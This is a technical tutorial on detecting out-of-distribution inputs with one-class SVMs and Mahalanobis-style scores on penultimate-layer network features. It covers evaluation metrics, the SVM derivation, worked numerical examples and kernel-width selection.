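# One-class SVM and Mahalanobis-distance scores on penultimate-layer features for detecting novel inputs

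## Novel inputs, network features and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, or familiar, and all others are called out-of-distribution, or novel. An image classifier in ordinary use will eventually receive pictures of things that none of its classes covers, and without a detector it assigns each one to one of those classes. Two statistical methods older than deep learning, the one-class support vector machine (SVM) and the Mahalanobis distance, can flag such inputs when fitted to the vectors that a neural network computes just before its final layer. Closely related work is called novelty detection, anomaly detection, one-class classification or open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021)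 observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields developed separately even though their methods overlap heavily.

### Softmax confidence on an unseen class

Suppose a network trained to sort small photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks is given a photograph of a dog. Its final layer computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all three exponentials. The probabilities add up to 1, with no share reserved for "none of these", and they depend only on the gaps between the logits. If the network computes logits of 6 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane, the probability of cat is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 99%. Subtracting 5 from every logit, which gives 1, −4 and −5, leaves that probability unchanged.

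The network is confident that the dog is a cat because fur and ears separate cats from vehicles, the dog has both, and training never required the network to tell cats from dogs. A network can also be confident about a novel input that looks nothing like its assigned class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to share whatever features separate the two animals. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains that softmax confidence drops near a decision boundary, the border between the regions that the network assigns to two classes. An input far from all the training data can therefore still get high confidence if it is also far from every boundary.

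*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor drives the network's confidence in some class towards 100%. The theorem does not directly cover ordinary images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but the paper also reports measurements on such images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean top probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes.

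So softmax confidence does fall on novel inputs, but not far enough to separate them cleanly from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues warn against dismissing it. They found that it scores 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, on a detection scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, and that purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. A detector fitted to features is worth using only if it beats that baseline.

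### Penultimate-layer features

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a classifier as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder maps an input x to a vector h(x) of D numbers, called the penultimate-layer or pre-logit features. The head multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b to get the logits, Wh(x) + b. D is usually between 512 and 2,048. It is 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks, and 1,024 for SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines closely.

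One reason to fit a detector to penultimate-layer features rather than pixels is that distance between pixel values is a poor guide to content. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by one pixel changes many values, but the cat stays the same. Salehi and colleagues note that an image may differ little from the others in raw pixels but a great deal in a learned representation. They also report that autoregressive models, which estimate an image's probability one pixel at a time, can assign higher probabilities to novel images than to familiar ones. Pixel data is also much larger. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and a table of how every pair of them varies together would need about 22.7 billion entries. For 1,024 features, the same table has about one million.

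The logits have even fewer dimensions, but they discard too much information. With ten classes and 512 features, changes along at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. A novel input can differ from the training data along those directions and still produce a confident prediction. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all scores computed from logits alone.

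Features can also fail to distinguish novel inputs from known ones, because training rewards the encoder only for keeping information that separates the known classes. Li and colleagues tested the dog example by training a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and using dogs as the novel class. The dogs' features largely overlapped the cats', and a Mahalanobis detector scored 53.7%, where 50% is chance. No detector that uses only the features can tell dogs from cats where their features coincide.

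Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five small-image datasets in turn, using the other four as novel data. Replacing softmax confidence with a probability model of the features gained 4.2 points on average. Another 7.4 points were still missing, which they attribute to overlap. This assumes the probability model fitted the features well, and a poor fit may explain some of the 7.4 points. In a second experiment, on five other datasets, they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The feature score was close to perfect on all five, which suggests that much of a detector's success depends on the features it is given.

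### The post-hoc recipe

A post-hoc detector works on an already trained network without changing its weights. Müller and Hein explain that practitioners mostly choose this approach because the best networks are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users could repeat that training with a detector built in.

1. Run the training images through the network and store the feature vector of each.
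2. Fit a compact description of the stored vectors.
3. For a test input, compute its features and a score S(x) that grows as they depart from the description.
4. Flag the input as novel if S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

The one-class SVM and the Mahalanobis score are two ways to carry out step 2. The SVM draws a boundary around most of the vectors, and the Mahalanobis score measures distance from class averages, scaled by the vectors' spread. Many other methods exist. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors, ten of them based on features and the rest on logits, activations, classifier weights or mixtures.

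The mean of a set of feature vectors is their coordinate-by-coordinate average. For D features, the covariance matrix is a D-by-D table whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature and whose other entries measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. To compute it, one subtracts the mean μ from each vector h and averages the products (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. The matrix matters because a deviation of the same size can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a value 5 above the mean is half a standard deviation away for the first and five standard deviations away for the second, but Euclidean distance treats the two alike.

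A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), equals 1 when the vectors a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the parameter γ (gamma).

Setting the threshold λ in step 4 requires no novel examples. A common method is to score familiar images held out from training and set λ so that 95% of them fall below it. Held-out images are safer to use because the network has already adapted to its training images, whose features may therefore be closer to the class averages. Some authors, including Müller and Hein, flip the sign of the score so that a low value means novel, which doesn't change the decision.

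### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A dog is a harder test for the airplane-cat-truck network than a page of handwritten digits. Benchmarks sort novel data into near-OOD, which closely resembles the training data, and far-OOD, which differs from it plainly. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing visibly in style or domain. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the familiar classes. Its far-OOD data are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

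Studies draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD data differently. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues abandoned a semantic rule for it and grouped the novel datasets by how hard they were to detect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead computed distances with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and sorted datasets into near, middle and far. They classed house numbers as middle for the CIFAR datasets and far for Tiny ImageNet. Far-OOD data is also not always easier to detect. *AOE* (2026) reports that the softmax baseline detected far-OOD data better than near-OOD data on CIFAR-10 (90.7% against 88.0%, on the same scale as before) but worse on CIFAR-100 (77.8% against 80.3%).

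### AUROC and FPR95

The scale used so far is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives a formula for this area as the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC therefore depends only on how the scores are ordered, and it can be computed without choosing a threshold. For example, if three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two novel ones score 3 and 5, the novel input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

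FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold λ is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower values are better. The name is short for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, where "familiar" is the positive answer.

Papers report FPR95 in more than one form. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis score for deep networks, gives the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate. This is the share of novel inputs caught, or 100% minus FPR95. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and a set of scene photographs as novel data, the paper's full method raised this rate from 45.6%, for the best earlier detector, to 90.9%, so FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

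Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, count novel inputs rather than familiar ones as the positive class. FPR95 then means the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) points out this discrepancy. Subtraction cannot convert one version into the other because they describe different points on the curve. Readers comparing FPR95 figures across papers therefore have to check the definition first.

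AUROC and FPR95 can also rank tasks differently by difficulty. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, on many novel datasets and reported the best of their 21 detectors for each dataset and measure. Their own dataset contains 655 ImageNet validation images that turned out to show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Novel dataset | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
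| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO (hand-checked images of unseen classes) | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is marginally easier than IN1k-OOD by AUROC but much harder by FPR95, with the detector accepting nearly two thirds of its images as familiar. Sampling error cannot account for the 16.8-point gap in FPR95, because the standard error of an estimate from 655 images is at most about 2 points. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still do poorly at the threshold that matters.

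### When novel inputs are rare

Neither measure depends on how common novel inputs are, although their frequency can matter more than anything else in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

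The detector catches 80 of the 100 novel inputs, but it raises 575 alarms, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. If half of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in about 94% of its alarms, with AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. This is why *What Information Matters?* (2026) cautions that AUROC can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare, and why the graph survey reports precision, the share of alarms that are right, separately for each proportion of novel inputs.

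Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise the same 495 false alarms, because the 95% setting rejects 5% of familiar inputs. It would catch all 100 novel inputs, but only about 17% of its alarms would be right. Accepting more of the familiar inputs, say 99%, would reduce the false alarms to 99, but it would also let more novel inputs through unless the two sets of scores are well separated.

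## How a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel encloses the features

A one-class SVM takes the stored feature vectors of familiar inputs and finds a small region of feature space that contains most of them. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues introduced it in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (2000), and a longer paper, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), gives the full derivation. They presented finding this region as an easier task than density estimation. A density model has to supply a value at every point, and some distributions have no density, while a detector only has to decide whether a point is inside the region.

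In 1963, Vapnik and Lerner proposed separating a set of unlabeled points from the origin with a plane. Their method could draw only flat boundaries and could not leave out stray points. The one-class SVM builds on this idea, using a kernel to allow curved boundaries and a parameter called ν (nu) to allow stray points to be left out.

### Separation from the origin in kernel space

For any feature vectors a and b, the RBF kernel k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²) equals the inner product Φ(a)·Φ(b), where Φ is a fixed nonlinear map into another space, here called kernel space. Kernel space has infinitely many dimensions, but the method never has to compute Φ, because its formulas use only inner products, which can be computed with k.

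Since k(a, a) = 1, every mapped feature Φ(a) lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. Since k(a, b) is always positive, any two mapped features form an angle of less than 90 degrees. The mapped features therefore all lie on one side of the sphere, and a plane can always separate them from the origin, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out. Such a plane often doesn't exist in the original feature space. For example, no plane can separate the numbers −1, 0 and 1 from the origin, because 0 is the origin.

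A plane in kernel space consists of the points v with w·v = ρ. The vector w sets the plane's direction, and the plane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖, where ρ is the offset. The plane cuts a cap off the sphere, and moving it outwards makes the cap smaller. Training a one-class SVM means finding the plane farthest from the origin that still has most of the mapped features beyond it. In the original feature space, the cap corresponds to a region that has a curved boundary and may be in several pieces.

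For n training features h₁, …, hₙ, the optimization problem is:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ over w, ρ and ξ₁, …, ξₙ

subject to w·Φ(hᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first two terms, ½‖w‖² − ρ, push the plane away from the origin. For a plane in a given direction at distance m from the origin, their minimum over the scaling of w is −m²/2, which decreases as m grows. The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far training feature i falls short of the plane, and it is zero for features on or beyond it. The third term penalizes these shortfalls, more heavily when ν is smaller.

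### The dual problem and the decision function

Solving for w directly is impossible in infinitely many dimensions, so the derivation replaces w with one weight per training example. It attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint on the plane and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian

L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ(w·Φ(hᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ.

At the optimum its derivatives with respect to w, ξᵢ and ρ are all zero. The three conditions are:

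- w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(hᵢ), so w is a weighted sum of the mapped training features.
- αᵢ = 1/(νn) − βᵢ, so each weight lies between 0 and 1/(νn).
- Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Substituting them back into L leaves the dual problem, which contains only the weights and the kernel:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(hᵢ, hⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

This problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A feature vector h from a new input then gets the value

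g(h) = Σᵢ αᵢk(hᵢ, h) − ρ.

The input counts as familiar if g(h) is zero or positive and as novel if it is negative. The novelty score S(x) is −g(h(x)).

The weights also show where each training feature lies:

| Weight αᵢ | Position of training feature i |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inside the boundary, or on it |
| Between 0 and 1/(νn) | Exactly on the boundary |
| 1/(νn) | Outside the boundary, or on it |

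Support vectors are the training features with positive weights. The others have no effect on g, so they can be deleted after fitting. Features with weights strictly between the limits (the middle row of the table) lie on the boundary, where g is zero. The offset ρ therefore equals the kernel sum Σⱼ αⱼk(hⱼ, hᵢ) for any such feature hᵢ.

### An example with three training features

Suppose the network has one feature, with training values −1, 0 and 1, and that γ = 1 and ν = 1/3. Then νn = 1, and no weight can exceed 1. The kernel value is e⁻¹ = 0.368 between neighbors and e⁻⁴ = 0.018 between the two ends.

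By symmetry the weights have the form a, b, a, with 2a + b = 1. If all three features lie on the boundary, the kernel sum at 1 must equal the kernel sum at 0:

1.018a + 0.368b = 0.736a + b.

The solution is a = 0.409 and b = 0.183, and the kernel sum at each training feature is ρ = 0.483. All three weights lie strictly between 0 and 1, which confirms that all three features are on the boundary.

For a test value of 0.5, the kernel sum is 0.5036 and g = 0.5036 − 0.4834 = +0.020, so the input is familiar. For a test value of 2, the sum is 0.1537 and g = −0.330, so the input is novel. The accepted region is the interval from −1 to 1. The middle feature touches the boundary because g falls to exactly zero there and rises on either side.

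### What ν controls

ν links the number of training features outside the boundary to the number of support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, as long as ρ is not zero:

- at most a share ν of the training features lies outside the boundary;
- at least a share ν of them are support vectors.

At most νn features can lie outside the boundary, because each of them has the maximum weight 1/(νn) and all the weights add up to 1. There must also be at least νn support vectors, since none can contribute more than 1/(νn) to that total. With an RBF kernel, the condition on ρ always holds because every kernel value is positive.

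With ν = 1/3 in the example, no feature is outside the boundary and all three are support vectors. Raising ν to 0.9 lowers the maximum weight to 0.370. The two end features reach this maximum and fall outside the boundary, while all three features remain support vectors. The value 0.9 lies between the share of features outside, which is two thirds, and the share that are support vectors, which is 100%.

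Both shares converge to ν with probability 1 as the training set grows, if three more conditions hold: the training features are independent draws from one distribution, that distribution gives no single point positive probability, and the kernel is analytic and non-constant, as the RBF kernel is. On small samples, the shares can be far from ν. In one of the two-dimensional demonstrations by Schölkopf and colleagues, with ν = 0.1, 3% of the points were outside the boundary and 24% were support vectors.

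The guarantee for finite samples covers only the training features. New familiar inputs can fall outside the boundary at a rate far above ν. The 2001 paper bounds the probability that a new familiar point lands outside a slightly enlarged region, but Weinstein (2009), in the lecture slides *Support Vector Novelty Detection*, calls this bound too loose for direct use in practice. It is safer to ignore the built-in boundary and set the threshold λ on held-out familiar images. This also avoids a problem with scikit-learn's widely used *OneClassSVM*, whose default of ν = 0.5 allows up to half of the training data to fall outside. Its scores are νn times as large as g, so they keep the same order, but a threshold set for one version will not work for the other.

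ν also determines how much influence a few bad training examples can have. Nguyen and Vien (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, call the method insensitive to outliers in the training data, while scikit-learn's *outlier detection* guide calls it sensitive to them. Either can be true, depending on ν. At ν = 0.5 no example can have more than twice the average weight, but at ν = 0.01 a single stray example can have a hundred times the average. The two-dimensional demonstrations show the same effect. A few isolated points in one corner had almost no influence at ν = 0.5, but they pulled the boundary towards them at ν = 0.1.

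At the other extreme, ν = 1, the constraints force every weight to equal 1/n, so the kernel sum is the average similarity to all the training features. Apart from a constant factor, this is a kernel density estimate (also called a Parzen windows estimate), which adds up small bell curves, one centered on each training feature. In the example, it gives 0.579 at the middle feature and 0.462 at the ends. The SVM with ν = 1/3 shifts weight from the middle to the ends until the three sums are equal. A smaller ν thus makes the score depend more on the edge of the data and less on how densely the interior is packed. At ν = 1, the optimization also stops determining ρ, because any sufficiently large value is equally good, so the user has to choose a threshold.

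### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, approached the same task with a ball instead of a plane. Their method, support vector data description (SVDD), looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the data. In kernel space, with center c, radius R and the slack penalty written in terms of ν, the problem is:

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(hᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

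The SVDD dual minimizes Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(hᵢ, hⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢk(hᵢ, hᵢ) under the same constraints on the weights as before. With an RBF kernel, every k(hᵢ, hᵢ) is 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the second sum is 1 and doesn't affect the solution. The remaining double sum is twice the one-class SVM objective, so the two methods find the same weights and the same boundary. The SVDD decision value R² − ‖Φ(h) − c‖² equals 2g(h).

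This equivalence is geometrically plausible because all the mapped features lie on a sphere. A small ball that covers some of them meets the sphere in a cap, and a plane could cut off the same cap. In the three-feature example, the ball has a squared radius of 0.517. The test value 0.5 maps to a point at squared distance 0.476 from the center, which is inside the ball by 0.041, about twice the SVM score of 0.020. The equivalence holds for any kernel that depends only on a − b. It fails for kernels where a point's similarity to itself varies from point to point, such as the plain inner product.

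### How the kernel width changes the region

The kernel falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1/√γ and to 0.02 at twice that distance, so a large γ makes it narrow. Refitting the three-feature example with ν = 1/3 and different values of γ gives:

| γ | Weights on −1, 0 and 1 | ρ | g(0.5) | g(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | 0.835 | +0.052 | −0.179 |
| 1 | 0.409, 0.183, 0.409 | 0.483 | +0.020 | −0.330 |
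| 3 | 0.339, 0.321, 0.339 | 0.355 | −0.043 | −0.338 |
| 100 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

At γ = 0.1 the middle feature is well inside the region and is no longer a support vector. At γ = 3 the region has broken into pieces, and 0.5 lies in a gap between two of them. At γ = 100 the SVM has memorized the training set and accepts almost nothing except the training features −1, 0 and 1, although the ν guarantee still holds.

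With γ = 100, the values 0.5 and 2 also get practically the same score. The kernel sum is never negative, so g cannot fall below −ρ, and every input far from the support vectors relative to the kernel's width scores almost exactly −ρ. A narrow kernel therefore misplaces the boundary and also loses the ordering of inputs, and changing the threshold cannot restore that ordering.

### Distances in hundreds of dimensions

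Penultimate-layer features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and distances between points in such spaces become large and nearly equal. Take D independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two random vectors has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D). For D = 512, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is 64, or about 6% of the mean, whereas for D = 2 the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

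Setting γ = 1, which worked well in one dimension, would now make a typical kernel value e⁻¹⁰²⁴. This is too small for standard double precision, which rounds it to zero. Each training feature would then have a nonzero kernel value only with itself, and all new inputs would receive the same score.

A suitable γ has to shrink in proportion to 1/D. Since version 0.22, scikit-learn's default has been γ = 1/(D × V), where V is the variance of all the numbers in the feature table taken together. The earlier default, 1/D, ignored the features' scale, so multiplying every feature by 10 would have changed the result. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses two other common rules when it applies an RBF kernel to network activations to test whether a model has forgotten certain data. The paper defines the kernel as exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)), so γ = 1/(2σ²), and sets σ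 to either √D or the median distance between pairs of examples.

| Rule | γ for 512 standardized, independent features | Typical kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn default | 0.00195 | 0.135 |
| σ = √D | 0.00098 | 0.368 |
| σ = median distance | 0.00049 | 0.607 |

The three rules agree to within a factor of four here, and each keeps typical kernel values well away from 0 and 1. They can disagree more on real features, because V includes differences between the features' averages, which add nothing to the distance between two examples. If some features are always large and others always small, the scikit-learn rule gives a smaller γ, and thus a wider kernel, than suits the spread of the data.

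A one-class SVM can still detect novel inputs when distances are concentrated. Suppose that novel inputs have the same spread as familiar ones, but each of the 512 features is half a standard deviation higher on average. Their mean squared distance to the training data rises from 1,024 to 1,152. Across familiar inputs, this mean has a standard deviation of only 32, so the increase of 128 is four standard deviations. With the scikit-learn default, the typical kernel value falls by 22%, which is enough to detect.

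The features of a real network are also correlated and tend to cluster by class, which spreads the distances out. If all the variation lay in ten directions of equal variance, squared distances would vary by about 45% instead of 6%, however many features the layer has.

### Features scaled to unit length

Some pipelines divide each feature vector by its length before fitting. For vectors of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so

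k(a, b) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)).

The kernel now depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and any information in their original lengths is lost. Squared distances are at most 4 in any number of dimensions, and at most 2 if no feature is negative, as after a ReLU. Useful values of γ are therefore much larger than for unscaled features. The scikit-learn default for γ is exactly 1 if the entries of the scaled vectors average zero, because V is then 1/D, and above 1 if their average is positive, because V is then smaller.

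A γ value from a paper is of little use without knowing how the features were scaled. For unit-length vectors, γ = 0.001 keeps every kernel value above 0.995, but for 512 standardized features it is a reasonable choice.

### Grid search on NovelCraft

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the more fully documented attempts to tune a one-class SVM on deep features. Its images show what an artificial agent sees while completing a task in a modified Minecraft. Some episodes contain objects, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT, that are absent from the training data. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to tell five familiar classes apart, removed its final layer, and scaled the resulting 4,096 features to between 0 and 1. They tried nine values of ν from 0.1 to 0.9 with nine values of γ, and kept the pair with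 the highest AUROC on validation images.

The best pair was ν = 0.8 and γ = 0.00001. This was the smallest γ in the grid, so an even smaller value might have done better. For NovelCraft+, a larger version of the training set, the best γ was 0.00178. The paper describes a grid of nine logarithmically spaced values from 0.00001 to 1, which does not include 0.00178. Nine such values from 0.00001 to 10 would include it, so the description probably contains an error.

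With 4,096 features between 0 and 1, no squared distance can exceed 4,096, so γ = 0.00001 keeps every kernel value at about 0.96 or higher. The kernel is then nearly linear in squared distance, and the score is close to the squared distance from a weighted average of the training features. Scikit-learn's default γ would have been at least 0.00098, about a hundred times larger, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The chosen ν is also far from what its definition would suggest, since it allows the boundary to leave out up to 80% of the training images. Such a boundary is useless for separating familiar inputs from novel ones, but its position does not affect the AUROC.

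The validation set used in this search contained 332 images from five novel classes, all different from the novel classes in the test set. Many users would lack such images. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) describes its own detectors as "not truly unsupervised" once labels guide their settings, and the same applies here.

Even so, the test AUROC was only 57.7%, or 58.4% with the larger training set. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel images, the first SVM also flagged every familiar image, and the one with the larger training set flagged about 90% of them. The kernel width probably doesn't fully explain these results. Feeney and colleagues count an image as novel even if the new object covers as little as 1% of it, and training a network to recognize five familiar scenes is unlikely to make its features capture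 a small unknown object in the background.

### Choosing γ without novel examples

Most users have no labeled novel inputs, so they can't choose the kernel width by ordinary cross-validation. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that data from a single class support the boundary from one side only, so the data don't determine how tightly it should fit. Users can detect a kernel that is too narrow by testing held-out familiar inputs, because the SVM will reject many more of them than expected from ν. But a kernel that is too wide produces a region that covers far too much space and still accepts those inputs, so the problem appears only when novel inputs arrive.

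Several methods try to choose γ from the familiar data alone. At the optimum, the quantity Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(hᵢ, hⱼ) rises from about 1/n for a very narrow kernel, where each feature vector is similar only to itself, to 1 for a very wide one, where all the vectors are similar to each other. *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) starts with a narrow kernel, widens it step by step, and stops when the second derivative of the optimal objective first reaches zero. In its experiments, this method produced boundaries that closely followed the shape of the data, and it also worked on high-dimensional data.

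The peak criterion requires a new fit at every width. In *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule that is quick to compute and reported results competitive with existing methods. In *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018) used a low-rank approximation of the kernel matrix, the n-by-n table of similarities between training examples. Rank helps in choosing the width because this matrix is close to the identity, which has full rank, when the kernel is very narrow, and close to a table of ones, which has rank 1, when it is very wide. Although the paper addresses SVDD, its criterion applies unchanged to the one-class SVM because the two methods are equivalent with an RBF kernel.

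More recent work offers more ways to choose the kernel width but does not settle which is best. *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026), a study of industrial monitoring, considers ten rules for setting the width of an RBF kernel from healthy operating data. One rule sets the width so that the average similarity between different examples equals a chosen target. With 512 standardized, independent features and a target of 0.5, that would give a γ of about 0.0007, between two of the values in the table above. Another rule involves fitting one-class SVMs and evaluating each width by the share of support vectors and the stability of the rejections.

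Another option is to tune γ on artificial novel examples. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), on sounds inside electric vehicles, describes adding synthetic anomalies to the validation set and warns that real anomalies may differ significantly from them. The same problem arises with image features, where a γ tuned to detect blurred or scrambled pictures may work poorly on a new breed of dog.

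A few real novel examples may be more useful. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) includes a standard one-class SVM that uses a few such examples only to select its settings, and examines how the number of examples affects the result. The tests use small tabular datasets, such as the Iris flower measurements, with at most 60 features, so they provide little evidence about deep networks.

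*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that existing methods for label-free selection bring limited benefit, and recommends reusing settings from labeled datasets with a similar structure. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) still describes label-free selection as an open problem, and cites an earlier experiment in its field in which selection by pseudo-validation failed.

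For penultimate-layer features, the scikit-learn default or the median distance gives a sensible but untuned starting value for γ. NovelCraft's best γ for its smaller training set was at least a hundred times smaller than the default, and nothing in the familiar data alone would have indicated that value. Without novel examples, refitting with γ several times larger and several times smaller at least shows how much the ranking of test inputs depends on γ.

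### Cost and approximations

The dual problem uses the similarity between every pair of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For the roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, it would take about 13 terabytes. A standard solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

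Schölkopf and colleagues adapted a faster method, sequential minimal optimization, which changes only two weights at a time. It cannot change just one, because the weights must always add up to 1. The method scales better than a standard solver, but the number of similarities it may need still grows with n².

Scoring also becomes slower as the training set grows. Each test input requires one kernel evaluation per support vector, and at least νn of the n training examples are support vectors. With ν = 0.8, 10,000 training images and 4,096 features, the detector has to store at least 8,000 vectors (131 megabytes at four bytes per number) and compare every new input with all of them. A smaller ν usually reduces the number of support vectors, but with a narrow kernel nearly every training example becomes one even when ν is small.

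The simplest remedy is to fit the SVM to a random subset. Feeney and colleagues used 10,000 of the roughly 133,000 training images in NovelCraft+. Subtracting the network's training time from their published totals leaves about 4.6 hours on a CPU for the smaller dataset, with some 7,000 images, and 45 hours for the subset of 10,000. The time grew tenfold for 1.4 times as many images, which is more than cubic growth would produce, so the totals probably include other work, such as extracting features from the full dataset. Fitting one SVM per class also reduces the computation, since it leaves out every pair of examples from different classes.

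Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an explicit map into a space of moderate size. Nguyen and Vien describe the procedure, which rests on the fact that the Fourier transform of an RBF kernel is itself a normal distribution:

1. Draw R random vectors ω₁, …, ω_R, with each coordinate normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2γ.
2. Replace each feature vector h with the 2R numbers cos(ω₁·h), …, cos(ω_R·h), sin(ω₁·h), …, sin(ω_R·h), all divided by √R.
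3. Fit a linear one-class SVM to the new vectors, for example by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in small batches.

The inner product of two new vectors is the average of cos(ω·(a − b)) over the R draws, and its expected value is k(a, b). Fitting no longer involves pairs of examples, so the time for one pass through the data grows in proportion to n. The computation needed to score an input depends on R and D but not on n. Nguyen and Vien also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, together with the SVM.

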